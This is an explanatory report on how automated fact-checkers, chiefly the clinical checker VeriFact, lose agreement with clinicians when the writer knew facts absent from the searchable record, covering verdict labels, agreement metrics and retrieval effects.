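# Information asymmetry between writer and fact-checker: how automated verification degrades when the checker lacks what the writer knew

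## How a fact-checking model reaches a verdict and what it can see

Automated fact-checking software compares the statements in a text with a body of evidence and labels each statement according to what the evidence shows. The idea came out of journalism, where a professional can take several hours or even days to check a single claim, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Developers now also run automated checkers over summaries, reports and medical notes, because language models produce long, fluent text faster than anyone can check it by hand. Every checker depends on the evidence it can search. Information asymmetry arises when the writer, whether a person or a model, had knowledge that the checker lacks.

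Just before discharge, a patient's daughter might tell the doctor that her father fell at home two days before he was admitted. If the doctor includes the fall in the discharge summary but nobody enters it in the hospital's notes, a checker that searches those notes will find no mention of it and cannot confirm the sentence, even though it is true. The checker would have the same notes and also find nothing if a language model had invented the fall.

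Real hospital data have this gap. The checker in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compares clinical text with the patient's electronic health record. It did worse on doctors' summaries than on a language model's, and the researchers named information asymmetry as one reason. Its evidence store (all the documents the checker can search) came from a public research database. The database holds notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but lacks notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department, specialist consultants and outpatient clinics (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). The doctors could draw on notes from other units and clinics, and on conversations that nobody wrote down.

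### From text to verdict

Guo and colleagues divide fact-checking into three stages: choosing the claims to check, finding evidence for them, and reaching a verdict with a justification. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses nearly the same sequence, except that a language model first breaks complex claims into smaller ones. According to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) set the pattern for checking long machine-written texts. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes current checkers of long texts as variations on one procedure, which splits the text, retrieves evidence for each piece, and adds up the verdicts. VeriFact follows this procedure closely, so it serves as the example here.

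The system first splits the text into single statements, called claims, and checks each one separately. One summary in the VeriFact study reported that the patient had needed vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. A language model turned that sentence into two claims, one about the drugs and one about the tube. Splitting matters because the patient's record may support one half of a sentence and contradict the other. Splitting can also introduce errors. From a sentence that listed several tests and negative findings, the model extracted the nonsensical claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes.

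Checkers for journalism can discard uncheckable claims at this point. Guo and colleagues give the example "I woke up at 7 am today", for which nobody can collect evidence. Medical histories contain many statements like that, and a checker that splits the whole summary into claims will search for evidence for all of them.

VeriFact breaks the patient's notes into short statements too. It stores each one as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and for every claim it looks up the statements with the most similar vectors. The more elaborate versions also match on shared words and then re-rank the results with another model. VeriFact retrieves between 5 and 50 statements as evidence, depending on the setting. SAFE sends queries to a web search engine instead.

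Next, a judge model, the language model in the checker that compares a claim with the retrieved evidence, assigns one of three labels. VeriFact instructs its judge to decide first whether the evidence addresses the claim. If it doesn't, the verdict is Not Addressed. If the evidence fully supports the claim, the verdict is Supported, and if the evidence contradicts the claim or supports only part of it, the verdict is Not Supported. In one example from the instructions, the claim is that a patient has a penicillin allergy, and the patient's record lists allergies to latex and a different antibiotic. The correct label is Not Addressed, because the record neither confirms nor rules out a penicillin allergy. The instructions also tell the judge to treat the retrieved evidence as correct.

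Finally, the system counts the claims under each label. In a machine-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims Supported, 2 Not Supported and 1 Not Addressed. One of the Not Supported claims was that the man was given a breathing tube because of worsening shock; according to the notes, doctors had inserted it for a procedure. The Not Addressed claim was that he had come in vomiting. Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use such scores to accept a draft or send it back for revision. However, the score covers only what the text contains, so leaving out something important doesn't lower it.

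### Truth, knowledge, storage and retrieval

A short formula shows what the verdict depends on. Write *c* for the claim, *E* for the evidence store, *R*(*c*, *E*) for the evidence that the search retrieves, and *J* for the judge model:

verdict = *J*(*c*, *R*(*c*, *E*))

The formula includes neither the truth of *c* nor what the writer knew, so these can affect the verdict on a given claim only by affecting what *E* contains.

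The patient's fall is a fact about the world. The doctor's belief about it is separate and could be wrong, since the daughter may have mixed up the dates. The evidence store would contain a record of the fall only if somebody had written it down and the note had reached the database that the checker searches. The retrieved evidence would include that note only if the search ranked it high enough.

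Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) formally define part of this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They take a set of parts *P* from a corpus *K* and ask whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* is the statement being tested. In this report's terms, *K* is the evidence store and *P* is the retrieved evidence. A statement can fail the test because *P* is the wrong passage, even if another passage in *K* supports it.

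Searches often miss relevant passages. With the record and the judge model held fixed, one version of VeriFact went from 70.9 to 88.8 percent agreement with clinicians on machine-written summaries when the number of retrieved statements rose from 5 to 50. A verdict of Not Addressed can therefore mean either that the search missed a passage a better search would find, or that the store being searched never held one, in which case no search will help. The judge model can't distinguish the two cases because it receives only statements that do not mention the claim.

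Passages can also be relevant to a claim without settling it. A note about bruises on the patient's hip, for example, would be relevant to whether the patient fell but would not establish that they did. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats whether the evidence is sufficient as a separate question from retrieval. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) also separates sufficiency from truth, since a claim may be true or false even when the available evidence does not settle it.

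A judge model also has general knowledge from its training, which is part of *J* in the formula but not shown separately. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, screened 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and classed 159 of them as ambiguous. In a fifth of those, the verdict depended mainly on knowledge that the document did not contain. In one case a model accepted a statement because it took "Red Devils" and "United" to be the same football club, a link that a human annotator might not have made. General knowledge can supply links like this, but not the facts of a particular event, such as whether a man fell in his kitchen.

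### Why Supported does not mean true

Even a checker that made no mistakes would judge claims against the notes rather than against what happened. The table shows the right verdict on the claim that the patient fell at home for each combination of what happened and what the notes contain.

| Did the patient fall? | What the notes contain | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, the claim is true | A nurse's entry about the fall | Supported |
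| Yes, the claim is true | Nothing about a fall | Not Addressed |
| Yes, the claim is true | "No recent falls", a mistake at admission | Not Supported |
| No, the claim is false | "No recent falls" | Not Supported |
| No, the claim is false | Nothing about a fall | Not Addressed |
| No, the claim is false | A fall, through a copying error | Supported |

When the notes don't mention a fall, the doctor's true sentence about the fall and an invented one both get the label Not Addressed, which is correct in both cases. A stronger judge model would assign that label more reliably, but it would be no better at telling the two sentences apart.

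A false claim can plausibly earn a Supported verdict too. Chung and colleagues point out that health records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that clinicians have copied from earlier notes, and that an error can remain in an old note after someone has corrected it in a newer one. A checker that treats the record as the truth will support any claim that repeats the error. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the systems do not assess the evidence itself. Rashkin and colleagues likewise do not judge factuality and leave source quality to a separate evaluation.

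The strength of a verdict as evidence of truth therefore depends on the record. If clinicians keep the record carefully, a Supported verdict is decent evidence that a claim is true. A Not Addressed verdict may reflect what the record covers more than whether the claim is true. If a hospital has not imported a new patient's earlier records, Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact to label a significant fraction of the text Not Addressed, even where the patient and doctor both know the facts.

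### Where the "not enough information" label came from

The simplest fact-checking systems sorted claims into true and false and had no label for missing evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) included one in a dataset large enough to train models on. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or, if no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute it, NotEnoughInfo.

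The annotators had to set their own knowledge aside. Under the guidelines, they had to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as NotEnoughInfo if the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. The label also depended on a search that could miss evidence. Regular annotators found about 72 percent of the evidence that expert annotators identified when they looked for every relevant sentence without a suggested time limit.

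Claims labelled NotEnoughInfo came with no evidence, so Thorne and colleagues had to simulate some for training. They paired each claim with a sentence from the closest-matching page or with a random one from anywhere in Wikipedia. A model trained on random sentences may learn to recognise irrelevant sentences, which is easier than recognising evidence that almost settles a claim.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew a related distinction for summarisation in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They called any content that the source document does not support a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not there. The two correspond roughly to Not Supported and Not Addressed. Added material may still be correct, and they called this a factual hallucination.

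Maynez and colleagues asked three annotators to mark unsupported content in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, four by neural models and one by the journalist who wrote it. All three annotators found the same kind of addition in 73.1 percent of the journalists' summaries, against 63.3 to 71.5 percent for the models. The journalists' rate was higher partly because each of their "summaries" was the article's opening sentence, which the researchers had removed from the article, and openings often contain details that the body does not repeat. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but the researchers left them out of the test for factual accuracy. For the best of the models, over 90 percent of the hallucinations were wrong. Counting unsupported content therefore did not distinguish well-informed writers from error-prone models.

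Current checkers differ in how they label missing evidence, which makes their results hard to compare. *OpenFC* (2026) has four labels, including one for conflicting evidence, and its not-enough-information label also covers vague claims and evidence that is too indirect. *LLMpedia* (2026) labels partial support "insufficient", where VeriFact would say Not Supported, and forbids its judge model to treat silence in the evidence as refutation. Seo and colleagues use only two labels, attributable and not attributable, so a claim that contradicts the evidence gets the same label as one that merely adds to it. The missing-evidence label is also still hard to assign correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* notes that in the second round of AVeriTeC, a shared fact-checking task, no system scored above 0.1 on the classes for missing and conflicting evidence.

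### How researchers score a checker

Researchers score a checker by comparing its labels with the consensus labels of human annotators. Suppose annotators have labelled 100 claims, 80 of them as Supported, and a checker produces the results below. A flag is any verdict other than Supported.

| | Annotators: Supported | Annotators: another label |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: Supported | 72 | 6 |
| Checker: flag | 8 | 14 |

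Percent agreement is the share of claims on which the two labels match, here (72 + 14) / 100, or 86 percent. For a group of annotators, it is the average over all pairs. The measure is easy to understand, but it makes a checker look better than it is when most claims have the same label. A program that labeled all of these claims Supported would reach 80 percent agreement.

Gwet's AC1 corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

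AC1 = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *p*ₑ is the sum of π(1 − π) over all the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one, where π is a label's average share across the two raters. Supported has an average share of 0.79 and flags have 0.21, so *p*ₑ is about 0.33 and AC1 is about 0.79. An AC1 of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, an older correction for chance, is only 0.58 for the same table because it drops sharply when the labels are unbalanced. Chung and colleagues chose AC1 because it is relatively insensitive to this imbalance.

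Sensitivity and positive predictive value apply to one label at a time. The sensitivity of a flag is the share of claims needing a flag that got one (14 out of 20, or 70 percent). Its positive predictive value is the share of flags that were right (14 out of 22, or 64 percent). Flagging more readily tends to raise sensitivity, but it usually produces more false alarms, which can lower positive predictive value.

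Whether a flag counts as right depends on what the annotators could see. In the VeriFact study, clinicians labelled each claim from the same notes that the checker searched. If the doctor's sentence about the fall had been among the claims, the clinicians would have found nothing about it in the notes, and the checker's flag would have counted as correct. So a positive predictive value of 64 percent means that 64 percent of the flagged claims lacked full support in the record, and the share that was false could be much lower.

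## The VeriFact experiment: one checker, two kinds of writer

Chung and colleagues designed VeriFact to catch errors in machine-written medical text, but they also ran it on summaries written by doctors. They had one summary of each kind for each patient, and the checker searched the same notes for both. They posted the study as a preprint in January 2025, published the final version in the medical journal *NEJM AI* that December, and updated the public dataset in August 2026. Most of the figures below come from the preprint, which gives results for every setting of the checker.

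### Two summaries for each patient

The researchers drew 100 patients at random from MIMIC-III, a database of records from a Boston hospital's intensive care patients between 2001 and 2012. To qualify, a patient needed at least ten notes in total. The last admission also had to include a discharge summary with a "brief hospital course" (the part that narrates the stay), plus at least two other physician notes. The median patient had 25 notes, 22 of them from the last admission.

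The first summary was the brief hospital course that a doctor had written when the patient left. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, wrote the second. It cut each note from the last admission into chunks of about 750 words, condensed each chunk to at most four sentences, and merged these into a short summary of the note. It then used the note summaries, in date order, to revise a running draft, compressing the draft whenever it grew too long. The model was not given the doctor's summary, so all its information about the patient came from notes that the checker could also search, while the doctor had both those notes and other sources.

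The repeated compression left the model's summaries much shorter, with a median of 164 words against 334 for the doctors'.

The same Llama model also prepared the claims and judged them. The researchers split each summary into whole sentences and, separately, had the model rewrite it as atomic claims, short statements that each make a single assertion. This produced 4,182 sentences and 9,108 atomic claims, or 13,290 in all. The released dataset has 13,070. Chung and colleagues write in its documentation that they removed exact duplicates within a document, which may account for the difference.

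### How the clinicians labelled the claims

Twenty-five clinicians labelled the claims, with three labelling each claim. All were co-authors of the study, so blinding mattered. They saw one claim at a time, without the summary it came from, and nobody told them whether a doctor or a model had written it. The blinding probably worked better for atomic claims, which the model had rephrased, than for sentences, where a doctor's clipped style could reveal who wrote them.

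Each clinician had a searchable file of the notes that VeriFact searched, which did not include the final discharge summary. Labeling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the consensus. For the 478 claims on which all three clinicians differed, two more physicians labeled the claim, and a third joined them to discuss it if they disagreed.

Because the consensus describes only the notes, a perfect checker would have scored 100 percent on both kinds of summary. A lower score on the doctors' summaries means the checker misjudged what the notes contained, which is a separate problem from being unable to confirm what the doctor knew.

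Later users of the data have described its labels differently, which matters when comparing results across papers. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, used the released data to train a summariser that makes fewer unsupported statements. They dropped 314 claims they could not turn into standalone checks. They describe Not Supported as explicit contradiction and put insufficient evidence under Not Addressed, whereas the VeriFact clinicians were instructed to use Not Supported for partial support as well.

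### Agreement on each kind of text

The researchers tried 72 configurations of the checker, varying how it searched, how many statements it retrieved, how it ordered them, and whether it searched the whole record or only the last admission. The table gives the checker's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus in each case. In the two-label version, Not Supported and Not Addressed count as one label.

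| Unit | Labels | Model-written | Doctor-written | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | Three | 88.8% | 64.9% | 23.9 |
| Sentences | Three | 92.7% | 66.8% | 25.9 |
| Atomic claims | Two | 89.3% | 79.2% | 10.1 |
| Sentences | Two | 92.8% | 78.5% | 14.3 |

At least one machine-readable copy of the preprint wrongly gives the three-label results for the doctors' text as 94.9 and 96.8 percent. The confidence intervals beside them run from 63.7 to 66.1 and from 65.1 to 68.5, so the correct values are 64.9 and 66.8.

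These are the best of many results, and the best configuration was not always the same, whereas a hospital would have to pick one in advance. The gap does not depend on picking the best configuration each time. With the configuration that did best on model-written atomic claims, the three-label fall was again 23.9 points for atomic claims and slightly larger, 27.7 points, for sentences.

Merging the two negative labels hardly changes the results for model-written text but raises agreement on the doctors' text by 12 to 14 points. The checker and the clinicians therefore often agreed that the notes did not fully support a doctor's claim and differed only on which negative label to use. VeriFact tended to assign Not Supported where clinicians assigned Not Addressed. The preprint attributes the lower agreement mainly to this confusion, but it does not explain all of the disagreement. Even with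 the labels merged, the best configuration for the doctors' atomic claims differs from the clinicians on whether the notes support the claim in about 21 percent of cases.

For sentences, VeriFact reached 92.7 percent agreement, compared with 84.7 percent among clinicians. For atomic claims, the figures were nearly equal, at 88.8 and 88.5 percent. The preprint's abstract suggests that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7 percent for sentences with the clinicians' highest agreement with each other, 88.5 percent, which is for atomic claims.

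The comparison is also uneven because VeriFact's score measures agreement with a consensus, while the clinicians' score measures agreement between individuals. A consensus is easier to match because voting cancels out some individual errors. If clinicians split two to one whenever they disagreed, each would match the majority on about 94 percent of model-written atomic claims and 87 percent of the doctors'. These estimates are somewhat high because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, VeriFact looks close to clinician level on the model-written claims, where it scored 88.8 percent, but not on the doctors' claims, where it scored 64.9 percent.

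### What the journal version changed

The preprint used a single judge model. According to the dataset's documentation, the final version used at least nine, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Some were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

The blog post *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the article's main results. Its figures need some caution because they are second-hand and the post gets the article's publication date wrong. The highest agreement it reports on model-written text is 93.2 percent. Within the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter judge did about 7 points better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and reasoning added another 4 to 5 points. The strongest judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

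The search also changed, so the rise to 93.2 percent can't be credited to better judges alone. In the preprint, the checker compared sentences with sentences and atomic claims with atomic claims, and it retrieved at most 50 statements. According to the blog post, the final version worked best when it compared atomic claims with whole sentences from the notes and retrieved 100 of them.

The same post reports that the journal version repeated the comparison for the doctors' summaries and again found substantially lower agreement, with the numbers in a supplement. Better judges evidently did not close the gap, though they may have narrowed it. Researchers with access to the released dataset could work out by how much, because it contains every judge's verdicts. All of these judges are also weak by the standards of late 2026.

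### How much of the fall comes from missing knowledge

The information asymmetry was almost certainly real. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) examined 200 admissions from the same database and used a language model to test whether earlier notes supported each fact in a discharge summary. They found support for 18.8 percent of the facts in summaries written by physicians, compared with 65.4 and 63.5 percent for summaries that two language models had written from those notes.

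Dua and colleagues' 18.8 percent comes from whole discharge summaries, so it is not an estimate for the VeriFact summaries. Whole summaries include follow-up plans and medication changes that a doctor may decide on only at discharge. The test was also strict. When the notes were too long to check at once, a single chunk had to fully support a fact, so a fact that depended on several notes could fail. The models had no source of information on the patients other than the notes, yet about 35 percent of their facts lacked support, which must reflect some mixture of invention, inference and evidence the test missed. Even if the test failed physicians' facts at the same rate, most of the difference between 18.8 and 65 percent would remain.

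So the doctors knew things that the notes lacked. It is harder to say how much this lowered the checker's agreement, because the two kinds of summary also differed in other ways.

#### The mix of labels

The most important difference is how often each label was correct. Missing notes increase the number of claims that should be labeled negative, and agreement is sensitive to that number.

Percent agreement and AC1 together give an estimate of how often clinicians chose Supported, because AC1's correction for chance depends on how evenly raters use the labels. For model-written atomic claims, agreement of 88.5 percent and an AC1 of 0.88 imply that more than 90 percent of the clinicians' labels were Supported. For doctor-written atomic claims, agreement of 73.3 percent and an AC1 of 0.64 imply a share between 60 and 67 percent.

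A program that labeled every claim Supported would probably match the consensus on more than 90 percent of the model-written atomic claims, slightly better than VeriFact's best two-label result of 89.3 percent. On the doctors' claims it would score between 60 and 70 percent, well below VeriFact's 79.2 percent. The program would never catch an error, but compared with this baseline, VeriFact added more on the doctors' summaries, where its agreement with the consensus was lower.

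The preprint's results from weaker configurations support the same conclusion. In the weakest, the checker retrieved five statements per claim and searched only the last admission. With two labels, it agreed with clinicians on 62.0 percent of model-written atomic claims and 68.2 percent of the doctors', reversing the earlier order. This is probably because a checker with too little evidence flags many claims, and nearly all of those flags are wrong when the notes support nearly all of the text. More of the flags on the doctors' summaries happen to be right.

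This checker scored 24 points lower when about a third of the claims needed a negative label instead of fewer than a tenth. For the reasons above, that drop should not be read as a loss of skill.

#### Disagreement among the clinicians

The clinicians also agreed with each other less on the doctors' text, even though they had the same notes for both kinds of text. Their agreement fell from 88.5 to 73.3 percent on atomic claims and from 84.7 to 66.6 percent on sentences. These drops of 15 and 18 points are about two thirds as large as VeriFact's. A checker can't closely match an unsettled consensus, so part of VeriFact's drop probably reflects claims that are hard for anyone to label.

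Subtracting 15 from 24 does not isolate the effect of asymmetry, because missing knowledge could also be one reason the clinicians disagreed. When the notes contain little or nothing about a claim, someone has to decide whether a loosely related entry "addresses" it. The instructions made this harder by defining Not Supported as covering claims that are "not supported, partially supported, or contradicted", because the first phrase could also describe a claim that is absent from the notes.

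The clinicians' votes suggest that they often recognised when the record did not address a claim. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement is 33 percent. Among model-written atomic claims that at least one clinician had labelled Not Addressed, agreement was 31 percent, about what would result if one clinician disagreed with the other two on every claim. Among the doctors' atomic claims with at least one such label, it was 46 percent, which is possible only if all three clinicians chose Not Addressed for at least 19 percent of them. For the doctors' sentences, the same calculation gives at least 26 percent.

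#### Vague and fragmentary text

Doctors write notes in fragments, lists and instructions, which a sentence splitter handles badly. The researchers judged 19.8 percent of the doctors' sentences to be invalid as claims, mostly because they were incomplete or vague, and no one can check an incomplete statement against a record.

When the model rewrote the doctors' text as atomic claims, the invalid share dropped to 0.4 percent, but the three-label fall shrank only from 25.9 to 23.9 points. The two-label fall shrank from 14.3 to 10.1. Bad grammar and stray fragments therefore explain little of the main result. But rewriting can hide vagueness without removing it. A model that turns a fragment into a full sentence has to guess what the doctor meant, and a wrong guess produces a well-formed claim that the notes don't support.

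Some claims are clear but still hard to judge, such as the claim that a patient's altered mental state resulted from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The notes recorded the mix-up, but physicians had attributed the mental state to an infection. VeriFact labeled the claim Not Supported when the retrieved statements were sorted by relevance, and Supported when the same statements were sorted by date. Disagreement over a claim like this is about how to interpret the notes, and more notes might not settle it.

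#### A judge that wrote half the test

Llama 3.1 70B wrote the model's summaries and then judged them. A model may more easily match its own phrasing to the evidence. It might also misread a note the same way when writing and when judging, although that would lower its agreement with the clinicians. The preprint did not test either possibility. The journal version uses judges from other model families, which could help settle the question if those judges show a similar gap.

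Compression may also have made the model's summaries easier to check. A summariser that repeatedly shortens its draft will tend to keep the major events of a stay, which several notes are likely to mention. The doctors' longer summaries had room for details that appear only once, which a search is more likely to miss. Such misses would lower agreement on the doctors' text even though the notes contained the information.

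#### Changing only what the checker can search

A cleaner experiment would keep the text fixed and remove notes from the checker's evidence store. One setting in the preprint comes close by restricting the search to the last admission, which excludes older notes, while the clinicians' consensus still rests on the whole record. In the configuration that did best on atomic claims, this restriction lowered three-label agreement from 88.8 to 83.6 percent on model-written text and from 64.9 to 62.6 percent on doctor-written text.

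The restriction removed few notes for most patients, so an effect of a few points is notable. It is puzzling that the restriction hurt checking of the model's text more, because the model had written its summaries from the last admission alone and all the notes it used were still available. Perhaps older notes state the patient's medical history more plainly than recent ones do. This setting creates an information gap between the checker and the annotators, not between the checker and the doctor who wrote the text.

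The experiment gives good evidence that this checker agrees less with clinicians on text by better-informed writers, and that a large part of the drop comes from confusion between the two negative labels. It does not separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effects of length, style and difficulty. The amount of missing knowledge is also specific to this database, and a checker with access to a hospital's full record should face a smaller gap.

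### The projection for edited drafts

Hospitals are more likely to run a checker on machine drafts that doctors have edited than on summaries that doctors write from scratch. Chung and colleagues expected doctors' edits to add information from outside the notes, which might degrade VeriFact's performance. They projected that agreement on atomic claims would drop "from 88.8% towards 79.2%".

The published projection, from 88.8 towards 79.2 percent, mixes results from two different tasks. For model-written atomic claims, the preprint reports 88.8 percent with three labels and 89.3 percent with two, but the 79.2 percent for the doctors' claims is a two-label result. A consistent projection would run from 89.3 towards 79.2 percent with two labels, or from 88.8 towards 64.9 percent with three. The published projection is nearly right for a checker that only separates supported claims from the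 rest, but it understates the possible fall by more than half for VeriFact as designed, with three labels.

Agreement on a model's draft that a doctor has edited should fall between the figures for summaries written entirely by a doctor and those written entirely by the model. If a fifth of the claims in the edited draft came from the doctor and resembled those in the doctors' original summaries, and the rest resembled the model's, agreement would be about 84 percent with three labels and 87 percent with two.

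The second assumption is doubtful. A doctor writing a whole summary repeats much of what is in the notes, but a doctor correcting a draft that already covers much of that material may mostly add what the model could not have known. The additions would then contain a larger share of claims outside the evidence than the original summaries did, and the three-label score could fall faster than the simple average suggests. On the other hand, many edits only delete text or fix its wording. The VeriFact study included no edited drafts, so its projection extrapolates from the two extremes.

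## Where the writer's knowledge is lost before it reaches the checker

The doctors in the VeriFact study had notes that the checker could not search. A writer's knowledge can also be lost earlier, when nobody records it, or later, when the checker has the right note but fails to use it. These losses need different repairs. For example, a better search may find a nurse's entry that the first search missed, but it can't find a patient's fall if nobody recorded it.

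### Knowledge that nobody recorded

A physiotherapist who watches a patient cross the room may write that he walked unsteadily and needed someone to hold his arm. If neither the physiotherapist nor the patient said so aloud, a recording won't contain it. This limits both ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and any checker that compares a note with the recording.

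Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, compared the treating therapist's note with the audio transcript for each of 45 rehabilitation sessions at one site. A language model split the notes into 862 claims, and five judge models read the full transcript and voted on whether it entailed each claim. For 475 claims (55 percent), the majority voted that it did not. The therapists knew these facts from watching and handling the patient, from measurements, from the chart or from their own clinical judgement.

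The exact share is uncertain. All five judges agreed on only 381 of the 862 claims, though they placed a similar proportion of those (59 percent) outside the transcript. In the draft notes, one model working from the transcript alone still reproduced 17 percent of the claims that the majority had placed outside it, and 8 percent of those that all five judges had. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but others could probably be inferred from the conversation. Some of the 475 facts may also be in the patient's chart, where a checker with access could confirm them.

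Making better use of the same recording recovered little of what the transcript lacked. Hossain and colleagues had models revise their drafts using a checklist of concepts from the transcript that the drafts had left out. Across three models, the share of the therapists' claims that the drafts recovered rose by 4.6 to 9.7 points for claims in the transcript, but by only 0.8 to 2.1 points for the rest. Although the experiment tested writing, a checker that searched the transcript would face the same limit.

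The loss is smaller when the work is mostly talk. On a public set of simulated doctor-patient conversations, the models' first drafts included 77 to 83 percent of the claims in the reference notes, compared with 17 to 43 percent for the rehabilitation sessions. Part of the difference arises because the therapists' notes were much more selective, with about one word for every thirteen spoken.

Hossain and colleagues suggest using video or sensors to record what a therapist sees. Neither would capture a clinical judgement, which the therapist would have to say aloud or write down separately.

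### Records outside the evidence store

Other facts are recorded where the checker can't search. Examples include the ward and outpatient notes missing from VeriFact and the earlier history of a patient who is new to a hospital. Chung and colleagues describe these gaps but did not measure how many claims each one affects. Their closest test restricted the search to the last admission, which lowered agreement by two to five points. Most of their patients had few older notes, so agreement could fall much further when more of the record is missing.

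A document in the store can also be missing part of its content. To protect patients' privacy, the public database replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders. Chung and colleagues report that the placeholders obscured the meaning of some passages and led to badly extracted claims and wrong labels. A hospital checking its own records would not have this problem, but an outside company working from redacted copies might.

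Checkers that search the web can't read private documents, and a paywall may hide most of an article. Some checkers don't even open the articles they find. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes one that gives its judge only the title, link and preview snippet of up to ten Google results. If a fact appears only elsewhere in the article, the judge won't see it, even when the search finds the article.

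Public coverage is also thinner for some subjects than for others. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, check claims from machine-written news stories without searching. It gave a wrong verdict, a wrong reason or no verdict for 39 percent of the claims in national and international stories and 80 percent of those in local ones. They suggest that local events appear less often in training data because they get less coverage. Most of the claims were false, so these figures are weak evidence of how the model would treat a local reporter's accurate story.

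Adding the missing sources to the store would close all of these gaps. Doing so may depend more on permission or payment than on better software.

### Evidence that the search misses

When the evidence is in the store, a better search can recover it. Chung and colleagues varied the number of statements that VeriFact retrieved for each claim. The table gives VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians, with Not Supported and Not Addressed counted as one label. In these runs the search covered the whole record, a second model re-ranked the results, and the judge received them in date order.

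| Statements retrieved | Atomic claims, model-written | Atomic claims, doctor-written | Sentences, model-written | Sentences, doctor-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.1% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| 25 | 86.0% | 78.8% | 91.7% | 78.3% |
| 50 | 89.3% | 79.0% | 92.1% | 76.7% |

Going from 5 to 50 statements raised agreement by 17 points on model-written atomic claims and 21 points on model-written sentences. On the doctors' text, agreement rose by 8 points for atomic claims and hardly at all for sentences. The model had written its summaries from notes in the store, so a wider search could find support for nearly every claim, whereas many of the doctors' claims had no support there.

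A formula makes the difference clearer. Let *s* be the share of claims that the record fully supports, *a* the share of those claims that the checker labels Supported, and *b* the share of the other claims that it flags. Then

agreement = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

A wider search can raise *a* by giving the judge supporting statements it would otherwise have missed. It helps *b* much less, because nothing in the record fully supports those claims. It could even lower *b* by giving the judge more loosely related statements to mistake for support.

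By the estimates in the previous section, *s* is above 0.9 for the model's atomic claims and between 0.60 and 0.67 for the doctors'. If *a* and *b* were the same for both kinds of text, the table would imply that *a* rose from about 72 percent to just over 90, while *b* fell from about 70 percent to between 50 and 60. The wider search would then have made the checker better at confirming supported claims and worse at catching unsupported ones. This assumption is crude because the doctors' supported claims were probably harder to match to the notes. If the wider search helped less with those claims, *b* fell by less, or not at all. Researchers could calculate both rates directly from the released dataset.

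#### Why a negative default can look like skill

The formula also explains how a judge that tends to give negative labels can look good on claims outside the evidence. A program that flags every claim without reading any notes has an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 1, so its agreement is 1 − *s*. That is less than 10 percent on the model's atomic claims, but 33 to 40 percent on the doctors'. On the doctors' sentences it would be at least 45 percent, because the clinicians' agreement figures imply that they labeled no more than about 55 percent of those sentences Supported.

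VeriFact had a milder form of this problem when it was given only five statements per claim, which is probably why it then agreed with clinicians more often on the doctors' sentences than on the model's. Someone who tested the checker only on claims outside the evidence could conclude that it judges well when it actually searches poorly.

#### When more evidence gets in the way

Agreement on the doctors' sentences fell slightly when going from 25 to 50 statements, but it fell in eight of the nine combinations of search method and ordering that covered the whole record. One possible cause is that a judge model uses evidence less well in a longer prompt.

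In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested this by surrounding the correct evidence with irrelevant text. Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle than near either end. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the five models tested and also the judge in VeriFact, scored 62 percent on one dataset with no evidence and 82 percent with the evidence alone. When the evidence was 70 percent of the way through a prompt of about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), the model scored 64 percent, barely better than with no evidence. The accuracy of Qwen3 32B, a newer and smaller model, varied much less.

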